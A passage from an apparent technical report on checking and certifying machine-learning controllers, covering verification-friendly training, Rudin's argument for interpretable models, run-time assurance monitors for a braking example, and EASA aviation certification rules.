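If the bounds are 1 and 3, the unit is always on, their product is 3, and the penalty is close to −1. If the bounds are −2 and 3, the unit counts as unstable, the product is −6, and the penalty is close to 1. The bounds are rough, but they can only overcount the unstable units.

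The study measured how each training step affected a classifier of handwritten digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. Each row adds a step to the row above.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images altered to fool the network | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With a penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| With the smallest weights deleted | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
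| With some units simplified | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

Adding the stability penalty then cut the time to 0.49 seconds and raised the proved share to 94.33 per cent. The first row covers only 100 images, each with a time limit of an hour instead of two minutes. Even so, most of the speed-up evidently came from having fewer and smaller weights.

The method helps less with larger changes and harder images. The proved share was 80.68 per cent when each pixel could change by 0.3, and 20.27 per cent for colour photographs at the larger of the two tolerances tested.

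In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness of the penalty. It depends on bounds for one tolerance, so verification can slow down again when the tolerance changes. Their method searches near the original image for one on which the units' behaviour changes most, then trains the network to reduce that change. They report that verification is up to 450 per cent faster than with other training methods, with no loss of accuracy, and that the gains hold across several tolerances.

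Neither method removes the exponential worst case, though *SART* (2026) argues that a solver doesn't always need a separate yes/no variable for each unstable unit. Both training studies tested image classifiers. Current solvers are already fast enough to check single decisions by ACAS Xu networks, so stable units would be more useful in closed-loop proofs, such as Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HorizontalCAS.

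## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Designers can also restrict a model so that people can follow it, whether or not this makes it easier for a program to check. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her subject is decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as granting parole or diagnosing an illness. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. Her argument runs as follows:

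1. Designers often justify a black box by fitting a simpler model that explains it. The explanation can't agree with the black box everywhere, because then nobody would need the black box.
2. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure, interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
3. Mistakes in the data or the model are harder to find in a black box.
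4. Designers should therefore try to build an interpretable model for every high-stakes decision.

Rudin suggests two possible rules to enforce the conclusion. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, recommend trying several kinds of model, tuning them all, and using the simplest if they perform about equally well. They suggest considering a neural network if the gaps in performance are large or the data are raw, such as pixels or sound.

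### Explanations that match the output but not the reasons

Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with a black box on 90 per cent of cases, nobody can trust the explanation, and therefore nobody can trust the black box either. The second step doesn't follow, because how often the two agree doesn't show how often the black box is right. Users can also catch many of the bad explanations by running the explanation model and the black box on the same case and ignoring the explanation when the outputs differ.

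Comparing an explanation's outputs with the model's can't reveal whether the explanation reaches the same output for a different reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and that a linear model can make this look like an effect of race.

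Suppose, for example, that a black box uses only age and gives scores of 8, 2 and 2 to people aged 20, 30 and 40. The best straight line through these points gives 7, 4 and 1, so it is too high by 2 for the 30-year-olds and too low by 1 for the others. If one ethnic group has a larger share of 30-year-olds than another, a linear model that includes ethnicity can reduce its errors by lowering that group's scores. It then appears to show that ethnicity lowers the score, although the black box never received ethnicity as an input.

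Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a simpler model that stands in for the whole black box, but not for every explanation of a single decision. As described earlier, a program can sometimes prove that certain inputs fix the output whatever the other inputs are, and that explanation is exactly true of the black box.

### Accuracy on structured data

Rudin's main example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

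- If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

No human wrote this list. A program called CORELS searched for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

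If λ is 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best list in under a minute by proving that it could skip most of the candidates. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's false positive and false negative rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information.

The comparison is weaker evidence about complicated models than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The list therefore shows that three rules can match a secret product. Rudin also cites more direct evidence for her claim, from two studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is also more relevant.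 The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

More recent benchmarks support the claim for some interpretable models but not for others. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 data sets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a curve for each input and usually a few for pairs of inputs, had the highest average AUC at 0.9188, only slightly above the boosted tree ensembles LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). However, it did especially well on the 16 synthetic data sets, and the averages imply that LightGBM was slightly ahead on the other 24, at about 0.909 against 0.908. The study's own two models, which are designed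 to be compact, were 0.008 and 0.014 behind the explainable boosting machine.

The gap can be much wider for single trees and linear models. The table summarises the macro F1 scores that *XNNTab* (2025) reports on seven data sets. An F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and macro F1 averages it over the classes. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | Average over seven data sets | Largest shortfall against XGBoost |
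|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.827 | – |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.806 | 0.072 |
| Random forest | 0.785 | 0.104 |
| XNNTab (interpretable network) | 0.809 | 0.064 |
| Single decision tree | 0.758 | 0.190 |
| Logistic regression | 0.580 | 0.616 |

The single tree was within 0.03 of XGBoost on two of the seven data sets and far behind on two others. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that CART doesn't search for the best tree overall, so a poor CART tree doesn't show that no good small tree exists. Finding a better one takes more computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluates 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, found that methods that explicitly keep the model small took significantly longer to train. In the same evaluation, explainable boosting machines were among the strongest methods for predicting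 numbers.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes similar results in drug research and public policy. On 16 classification tasks from drug research, ensembles were more accurate than trees and rule lists, but the loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model was limited. A study of public policy problems found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

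Pretrained models may again widen the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models. TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, can make predictions for a new table without further training. In 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that it beat tuned boosted trees on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. If it also beats additive models by a similar margin, choosing an interpretable model sacrifices more accuracy on small tables than a comparison with boosted trees suggests.

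Even a small accuracy gap can matter, since a black box that is half a percentage point more accurate makes 5,000 fewer mistakes in a million decisions. Rudin and Carlson reply that the cases a model handles in use usually differ from its training data, so a small lead on a benchmark may not carry over. This justifies ignoring a lead of 0.001, but not one of 0.19.

### What Rudin claims about images

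Rudin claims that designers can build some interpretability into neural networks for computer vision without losing accuracy. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in the field, and she doesn't suggest that a small tree or rule list could match a neural network on photographs. She says that keeping only a few pixels makes no sense as a form of interpretability.

Rudin's example is a network that classifies birds. Its last stage compares parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, adds up the similarities for each species, and picks the species with the highest total. The similarities are the basis of the decision, so they can't be inconsistent with it, as a separate explanation can. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes their designers built them from.

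Comparing image parts makes only the last stage of the network easy to follow. Ordinary network layers still compute how similar two parts are, so there is no rule a person can read to learn why the network scores two throats as similar. The comparison stage doesn't help a solver either, because the solver would still have to reason through all the earlier layers.

### Why many good models often include a simple one

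Rudin's explanation for the small gaps is that many data sets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F of models as

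{f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ},

where the errors are those on the training data and θ is the loss of accuracy that the designer accepts. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

The higher the ratio of good models to all models in a class, the more likely it is that at least one good model is simple. Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1 per cent of them are nearly as good as the best. If 526 models are simple, and they are spread through the class like a random sample, the chance that none of them is among the 1,000 good ones is about 0.5 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the models are good, 5,156 must be simple for the chance to be that low.

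Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample. They also prove a more realistic version of their result, which requires that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it and that models close together have similar errors. Parity, the worst case for trees described earlier, fails the first condition because no small tree comes close to it.

Designers usually can't check these conditions directly. Semenova and colleagues suggest a practical indicator. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a data set, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) measured the ratio on 19 data sets and found that it was larger for simpler classes, such as shallow trees. This support is weaker than it seems, because under the 2019 definition a model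 is good if it comes close to the best in its own class. A class of shallow trees can therefore have a high ratio even if all of them are worse than a deep tree.

In her 2025 essay, Rudin restricts the argument to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently, so no model can predict arrests perfectly. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, which leads designers to choose simpler types of model. It also makes more models look equally good. Rudin agrees that neural networks dominate on problems where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph shows a chair.

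The diagonal braking rule from the section on inputs shows part of this effect. The best tree with five leaves gets 90 per cent of inputs right, 10 points behind the exact rule. Suppose a random 30 per cent of the actions recorded in the training data are wrong. The exact rule then differs from the records in 30 per cent of cases and the tree in 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34 per cent, so the measured gap shrinks to 4 points.

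### Finding mistakes in the data

Rudin started working on interpretable models through a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, including manhole fires and explosions. The records were messy, and some dated from the 1880s or 1890s. The methods she tried differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. But power engineers could read the simple models and comment on them, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

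The best-known medical case is a model of pneumonia risk that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In an earlier project, researchers had tried to predict which patients were at low enough risk of dying to recover at home. A program trained on hospital records learned the rule that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Sending them home on the basis of this rule would have put them in danger. A neural network was the most accurate model in that project, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed. Caruana's team later trained an additive model that was about as accurate as a random forest and let doctors see and remove the effect of asthma.

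Someone who suspected the problem could also have found it in the neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes for a few patients and checking whether the predicted risk fell. The readable model has an advantage when nobody suspects a problem. Another of Rudin's examples is less persuasive as a case for interpretable models. Researchers found that a neural network for reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable", printed on some images to indicate the type of equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed this, so the example supports inspecting models in general.

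Simple models also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with the three entries the rule list needs.

The main objection is that people don't necessarily notice errors in a model they can read. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting its large mistakes. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews studies in which explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and sometimes made them do so more often. Miller cautions that these studies used members of the public and low stakes, so experts may behave differently. The power engineers and the pneumonia doctors also had an easier task because they reviewed a whole model before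 anyone relied on it. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for reviewing a model than for supervising its individual decisions.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that medicine doesn't require an explanation of how its other tools work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on these drugs because careful trials showed that they work. London argues that demonstrated accuracy and reliability should likewise count for more than an explanation in medical AI.

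The pneumonia case shows why a model needs to be tested in a trial as well as on existing records. Testing it on more hospital records would have confirmed that asthma patients rarely die, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would have revealed the danger, but only by exposing some patients to it. London's comparison with drugs holds for a model that has passed such a trial, but few models have the evidence that a drug needs for approval.

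Trials also work best when the outcome happens often enough to count. As calculated earlier, confirming the small difference in near mid-air collisions between the ACAS Xu table and its last network would take about 260 million encounters. Flight trials could never approach that number, so collision avoidance has to rely on simulation and proof as well.

### Understanding a model without being able to use it

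Miller accepts that an interpretable model helps people understand a recommendation, but he doubts that this helps them decide. People making difficult decisions need to know what the options are, what might follow from each, and how they compare. An interpretable model gives one recommendation and shows how it arrived there, so people would have to work out the case for the alternatives themselves.

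He proposes tools that give evidence instead of recommendations and leave the decision to the user. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could have any of seven causes. The tool highlights the three likely ones and, when the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, lists the evidence for and against it. The lesion's position, colour and bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it.

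An interpretable model is well suited to supplying this evidence. An additive model scores each possible diagnosis by adding one number per symptom, and the positive and negative numbers are the two lists the doctor needs. Rudin also points out that COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it. Miller's objection is therefore mostly about how a tool presents its results, and designers can meet it without giving up interpretability.

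Miller acknowledges that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. He intends his approach for infrequent decisions made by an accountable person who has time to think. This excludes systems like ACAS Xu, which issues an advisory every second.

### How far the argument reaches controllers

Rudin's claim about accuracy doesn't apply to a controller that copies a reference table. The table gives one answer for each state, so the problem has no noise, and in her 2025 essay she excludes such problems. This is consistent with the 2018 study, in which single decision trees copied the ACAS Xu table poorly.

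Controllers can still have many near-equal rules because many of their decisions barely affect the outcome. Kinská and colleagues, for example, found trees of at most 15 nodes for almost twice as many control problems once they allowed a loss of one in a million. These problems have large Rashomon sets when rules are judged by performance instead of agreement with a table. A designer can therefore apply Rudin's advice to a controller by looking for a small tree with nearly the same collision rate as the table, even if their outputs often differ. The comparison in the 2018 study counted only differences in output, so it doesn't show whether such a tree exists for ACAS Xu.

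The reasons for wanting a readable model are also different for controllers. Rudin's typical user is a judge or doctor who looks at one prediction and can overrule it. A pilot with a few seconds to follow a turn advisory has no time to study the rule behind it, and when a train brakes automatically, no one has to be convinced first. A readable controller could instead help the engineers who review it before installation and the investigators who examine it after an accident.

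Reviewers find different mistakes by reading a model than by proving properties of it. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. A solver would have found the asthma error only if somebody had thought to require that asthma never lower the predicted risk, whereas a doctor reading the model could notice the error without having anticipated it. However, readers miss failures that depend on a rare state or a long sequence of decisions. The four-leaf braking tree and the 31-node Pong tree are both small enough to read, but it took a step-by-step calculation and a solver to find the starting positions from which they fail.

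Some models offer both benefits. In an additive model with one curve per input, each curve can take its worst value in a region independently of the others, so adding up the worst values gives the exact worst score. The two-unit braking network is such a model, since one unit depends only on the distance and the other only on the speed. In the near-and-fast region, the distance contributes at least −20 and the speed at least 20, so with the constant 5 the lowest output is 5, as the earlier check found. Curves for pairs of inputs bring back the difficulty of tree ensembles, because two curves that share an input may reach their worst values at different values of that input. ACAS Xu would probably need such pairs, since the right direction to turn depends jointly on the intruder's position and heading.

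## When exact checking should decide the type of model

Suppose a designer can prove a safety property of one model but not of another, and the unproved model makes fewer mistakes in tests. Some engineers would exclude the unproved model. Others would weigh the proof against the proved model's extra mistakes. A third group would use the unproved model but let a simpler, checked component overrule it.

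### Proof as an entry requirement

The argument for excluding unproved models starts from how rare catastrophic failures must be. For large passenger aircraft, the usual target is about one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need some 340 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. A good average over a few million test cases is therefore far too little evidence that a model meets the target.

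Copies of a model also share its faults, so if a network turns an aircraft the wrong way in some rare encounter, every aircraft that carries it will make the same mistake in that encounter. A proof attempt can find such a fault before it shows up in flight, as the backward search on the ACAS Xu networks did.

For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues require the system to give the reference table's advisory in every grid state, which is stricter than any accuracy target, and they want the architecture to guarantee this. Their rule still allows neural networks, because a safety net can correct even a poor network. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* likewise reports that high accuracy isn't enough for certification. Developers also have to trace each function to a documented requirement and show what happens with invalid inputs or degraded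 sensors.

The weakness of choosing a model because it can be checked exactly is that a proof rules out only the failures someone specified. A braking table can satisfy the property it was checked against and still cause a crash that the property doesn't cover.

### Weighing proof against accuracy

London argues that demonstrated reliability should count for more than an explanation, and the same argument applies to proofs. If a model without a proof would prevent more deaths than one with a proof, excluding it leads to more deaths.

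The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts part of this argument. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, in some cases one that conventional methods could not achieve, but that AI must not lower safety expectations. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft guidance, describes a proposal called net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, without giving credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for a one-level reduction in the required rigour of its development. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic kinds of failure.

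A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the checked model has two ordinary failures per million operations and the network has one, and each failure kills one person. Suppose also that the network has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault, which causes a single disaster with 500 deaths before the operators ground the fleet. Over N million operations, the expected number of deaths is 2N for the checked model and N + 0.1 × 500 = N + 50 for the network. The network therefore has fewer expected deaths only above 50 million operations.

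| Invented assumptions | Expected deaths, checked model | Expected deaths, network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million operations, as above | 200 | 150 |
| Only 10 million operations | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of a hidden fault is 30% | 200 | 250 |
| Fault goes uncorrected, one disaster per 10 million operations | 200 | 600 |
| Checked model also has a 10% chance of such a fault | 250 | 150 |

At 100 million operations, the checkable model becomes the better choice once the chance that the network has a hidden fault exceeds 20 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance, because a hidden fault is by definition one that the tests missed. More testing helps only if the tests resemble real operations. If the fault can cause a disaster at most once, more operations favour the network, because its small advantage adds up while the loss stays fixed. If the disaster can recur, the loss also grows with the number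 of operations, and the network is worse however many there are.

The last row shows why a proof does not always settle the choice. A proof reduces the chance of only those hidden faults that the proved property excludes. If the most likely fault is a wrong assumption about the aircraft or a missing requirement, the checked model may have it too, and the network is the better choice because it performs better on average.

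The calculation also assumes that the ordinary failure rates are known. Distinguishing a rate of one failure per million trials from a rate of two takes about 12 million trials of each model, and most comparisons of controllers have far fewer.

Weighing therefore works best when failures are frequent enough to count, harm few people at a time, and are corrected quickly. An emergency brake in a large fleet of cars could qualify. When a single failure can kill hundreds and there are few operations to learn from, the result depends almost entirely on a number nobody can defend, so a fixed rule is easier to justify.

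### A checked component that can overrule the network

Run-time assurance tries to keep the network's performance without having to prove anything about the network. An early version, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, is called Simplex. It has three parts besides the network:

- a simple backup controller that is safe but may perform poorly
- a monitor that checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the network's next action went ahead
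- a switch that hands control to the backup when the answer is no

For the braking vehicle, the backup is to brake until the vehicle stops. This works from any recoverable state, meaning that the distance d is greater than v²/16 at speed v. When the network chooses "carry on", the vehicle covers v metres before the next decision. The monitor therefore allows the action only if

d − v > v²/16.

At 41 m and 21 m/s, where the braking table outputs "carry on" and the vehicle crashes, the left side is 20 and the right side is 27.6. The monitor therefore overrules the table, and the vehicle can stop with 13 m to spare.

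The proof has three steps: the vehicle starts in a recoverable state, every action the monitor allows leads to another recoverable state, and braking avoids the obstacle from every recoverable state. The vehicle therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. The engineer still has to verify the code of the monitor, the switch and the backup, but that code is short. The engineer can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

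The monitor has to look ahead by at least one decision period, plus any delay in the brakes, or it may switch too late to prevent a collision. Suppose it checks only whether the vehicle could stop if it braked now. When the vehicle is 41 m from an obstacle and moving at 21 m/s, it could still stop, so the monitor allows "carry on". A second later the obstacle is 20 m away, and the vehicle hits it at 11 m/s even with its brakes fully on.

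A monitor that overrides the network too often removes the benefit of having one. At 21 m/s, the rule above intervenes at 48.6 m. If the sensors can be wrong by 5 m and 2 m/s, the monitor must assume the worst case and intervene at 61 m. If it must also allow for a wet road that halves braking strength, the distance grows to 94 m, which is beyond the sensor's 80 m range. At that speed the vehicle would brake hard for anything it detected, and the network would never control the response. Needless braking also endangers the traffic behind and tempts people to switch the system off.

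Returning control to the network also needs care. After one second of braking from 41 m and 21 m/s, the vehicle is 24 m from the obstacle at 13 m/s, and the monitor would let the network drive again. A second later, the monitor would have to brake at full force, and the vehicle would stop less than half a metre from the obstacle. The proof would still hold, but the ride would be uncomfortable, so engineers usually add a second, stricter condition for returning control.

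The clearest evidence that such a design can work is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that US Air Force F-16s have carried since 2014. The system continually predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up, and compares that path with a terrain map. It takes control from the pilot when any further delay would make the recovery too late. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding collisions, because pilots would have turned off a system that interrupted them unnecessarily. The system's record supports the switching mechanism, although a neural network's mistakes may differ from a pilot's.

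The design depends on having a safe backup. A car can stop, and a fighter heading for the ground can pull up. An aircraft in a close encounter may have no action that is always safe, and finding the states from which one exists is the same hard closed-loop problem. ACAS Xu is also itself the last resort that overrules the normal flight path, so a network that replaces its table replaces the checked component. A monitor for that network would need another collision-avoidance rule to fall back on, and if that rule were good enough, the aircraft could use it instead of the network.

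The monitor also has to measure the danger independently of the network. If the network estimates the distance to obstacles from a camera image and misses one, a monitor that uses the same estimate will miss it too.

### What regulators ask of the model type

Aviation authorities set requirements according to what happens if a function fails. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and the requirements become less strict through levels B, C and D to level E, which covers functions that don't affect safety.

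*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, uses three variants of a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera images to show how one network can fall under different levels.

| Use of the same network | Level |
|---|---|
| Reads the sign aloud to the pilot | D |
| Warns the pilot, then brakes if there is no reaction | C |
| Guides an autonomous aircraft along the taxiway | B or A |

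For the level D variant, they show how a developer can meet the objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. They treat the training images as the network's requirements and review them as such. Their synthetic data set has 500 images, 150 of them for testing. Even a perfect score on 150 independent images would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network fails on fewer than 2 per cent of such images.

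Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have since shown that learned components are compatible with conventional processes up to level C in selected applications, including a runway sign classifier. They write that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. These results are research demonstrations, not an authority's approval of a product.

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, EASA states that it will initially accept supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, only where no item in the learned part is at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no labels, it accepts only level D. EASA cites limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for showing compliance at the highest levels. The paper is not binding, and EASA expects to revise it.

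Issue 02 does not exclude any family of models. It classifies methods by how they learn, so a decision tree trained on labelled data appears to be subject to the same limit as a deep network, even if a program can check every leaf. A decision diagram compiled from a table involves no training, so it would presumably count as conventional software. However, EASA observes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI built on explicit logic and knowledge.

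Exact checking might also reduce what a developer has to show about the training program. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need to be qualified if its outputs are fully and independently verified. A training program that produces a small decision tree seems to meet this condition if an engineer then checks every leaf, though EASA doesn't discuss this case.

Issue 02 accepts run-time assurance for the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain a model or assure its training. It suggests monitoring the output and switching to a traditional backup when needed. It also calls this backup a safety net, but the backup is different from the correction tables for ACAS Xu. The backup may have to be independent of the learned part, and it can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment. In conventional designs, an independent backup can allow a lower assurance level for the component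 it guards. Issue 02 rules out such reductions for items within the learned part, so adding a monitor doesn't clearly make a network acceptable for level A or B functions.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, which covers supervised and unsupervised learning (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. The public had three months to comment, and a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA was still moving towards these area-specific requirements (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

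In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and systems that act without a person present. The announcement doesn't mention the limit on levels A and B, and Issue 02 remains the published guidance until Issue 03 is final. If the limit stays and the proposed credit for net safety benefit is adopted, a level B function might drop to level C and so be allowed to use a neural network.

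The proposed issue could also complicate the case for safety nets. Christensen and colleagues explain that it splits the requirement for generalisation bounds in two, so a developer has to give one bound in advance and confirm another after training. Checking every grid point meets the second requirement, but the statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the first for large networks. The researchers present the split as an advantage, but it seems to leave the first requirement unmet.

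Outside aviation, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, comes closer to excluding a technique by name. It marks artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at the highest three of its four safety levels. The entry covers only that use and doesn't distinguish a small decision tree from a deep network.

### Questions that settle a case

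Exact checking can't determine the choice of model until engineers have written down the property to check in formal terms. They can write "if near and fast, brake" as a few inequalities, but not "recognise every pedestrian". When they can't state the property formally, they can still look for a condition on the output that a monitor could check, such as one on the stopping distance.

The number of inputs then determines which models can pass. With 20 grid values per input, and at the speed measured for an ACAS Xu network, running the network on every grid point takes about two minutes for six inputs, 190 days for ten and 200 years for twelve. Requiring exact checks of single decisions therefore excludes hardly any models with six inputs, since even a neural network passes if its inputs are rounded to the grid. With hundreds of inputs, the requirement excludes neural networks and most large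 tree ensembles, unless the property concerns only small regions or the designer has restricted the model to make checking easy.

The choice of model also depends on whether the engineer has a reference, such as a table that defines the right action in every state. If so, the engineer can compare any smaller form with the table and correct it, so the choice of form affects the resources needed more than safety. The important check is then of the table itself. Without a reference, the engineer can choose any rule that satisfies the required properties, and a small tree may do so even if it often disagrees with a good network.

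The decision diagrams don't fit on an ACAS Xu computer with less than 12 MB of memory to spare, so only the networks are left. The diagrams are also not an option if the system has to add up scores for several intruders.

The choice also depends on how often the model will change. A proof that takes weeks can be worthwhile for a collision-avoidance table that stays the same for ten years. A model retrained every month needs a check that finishes overnight, or a monitor whose proof doesn't involve the model.
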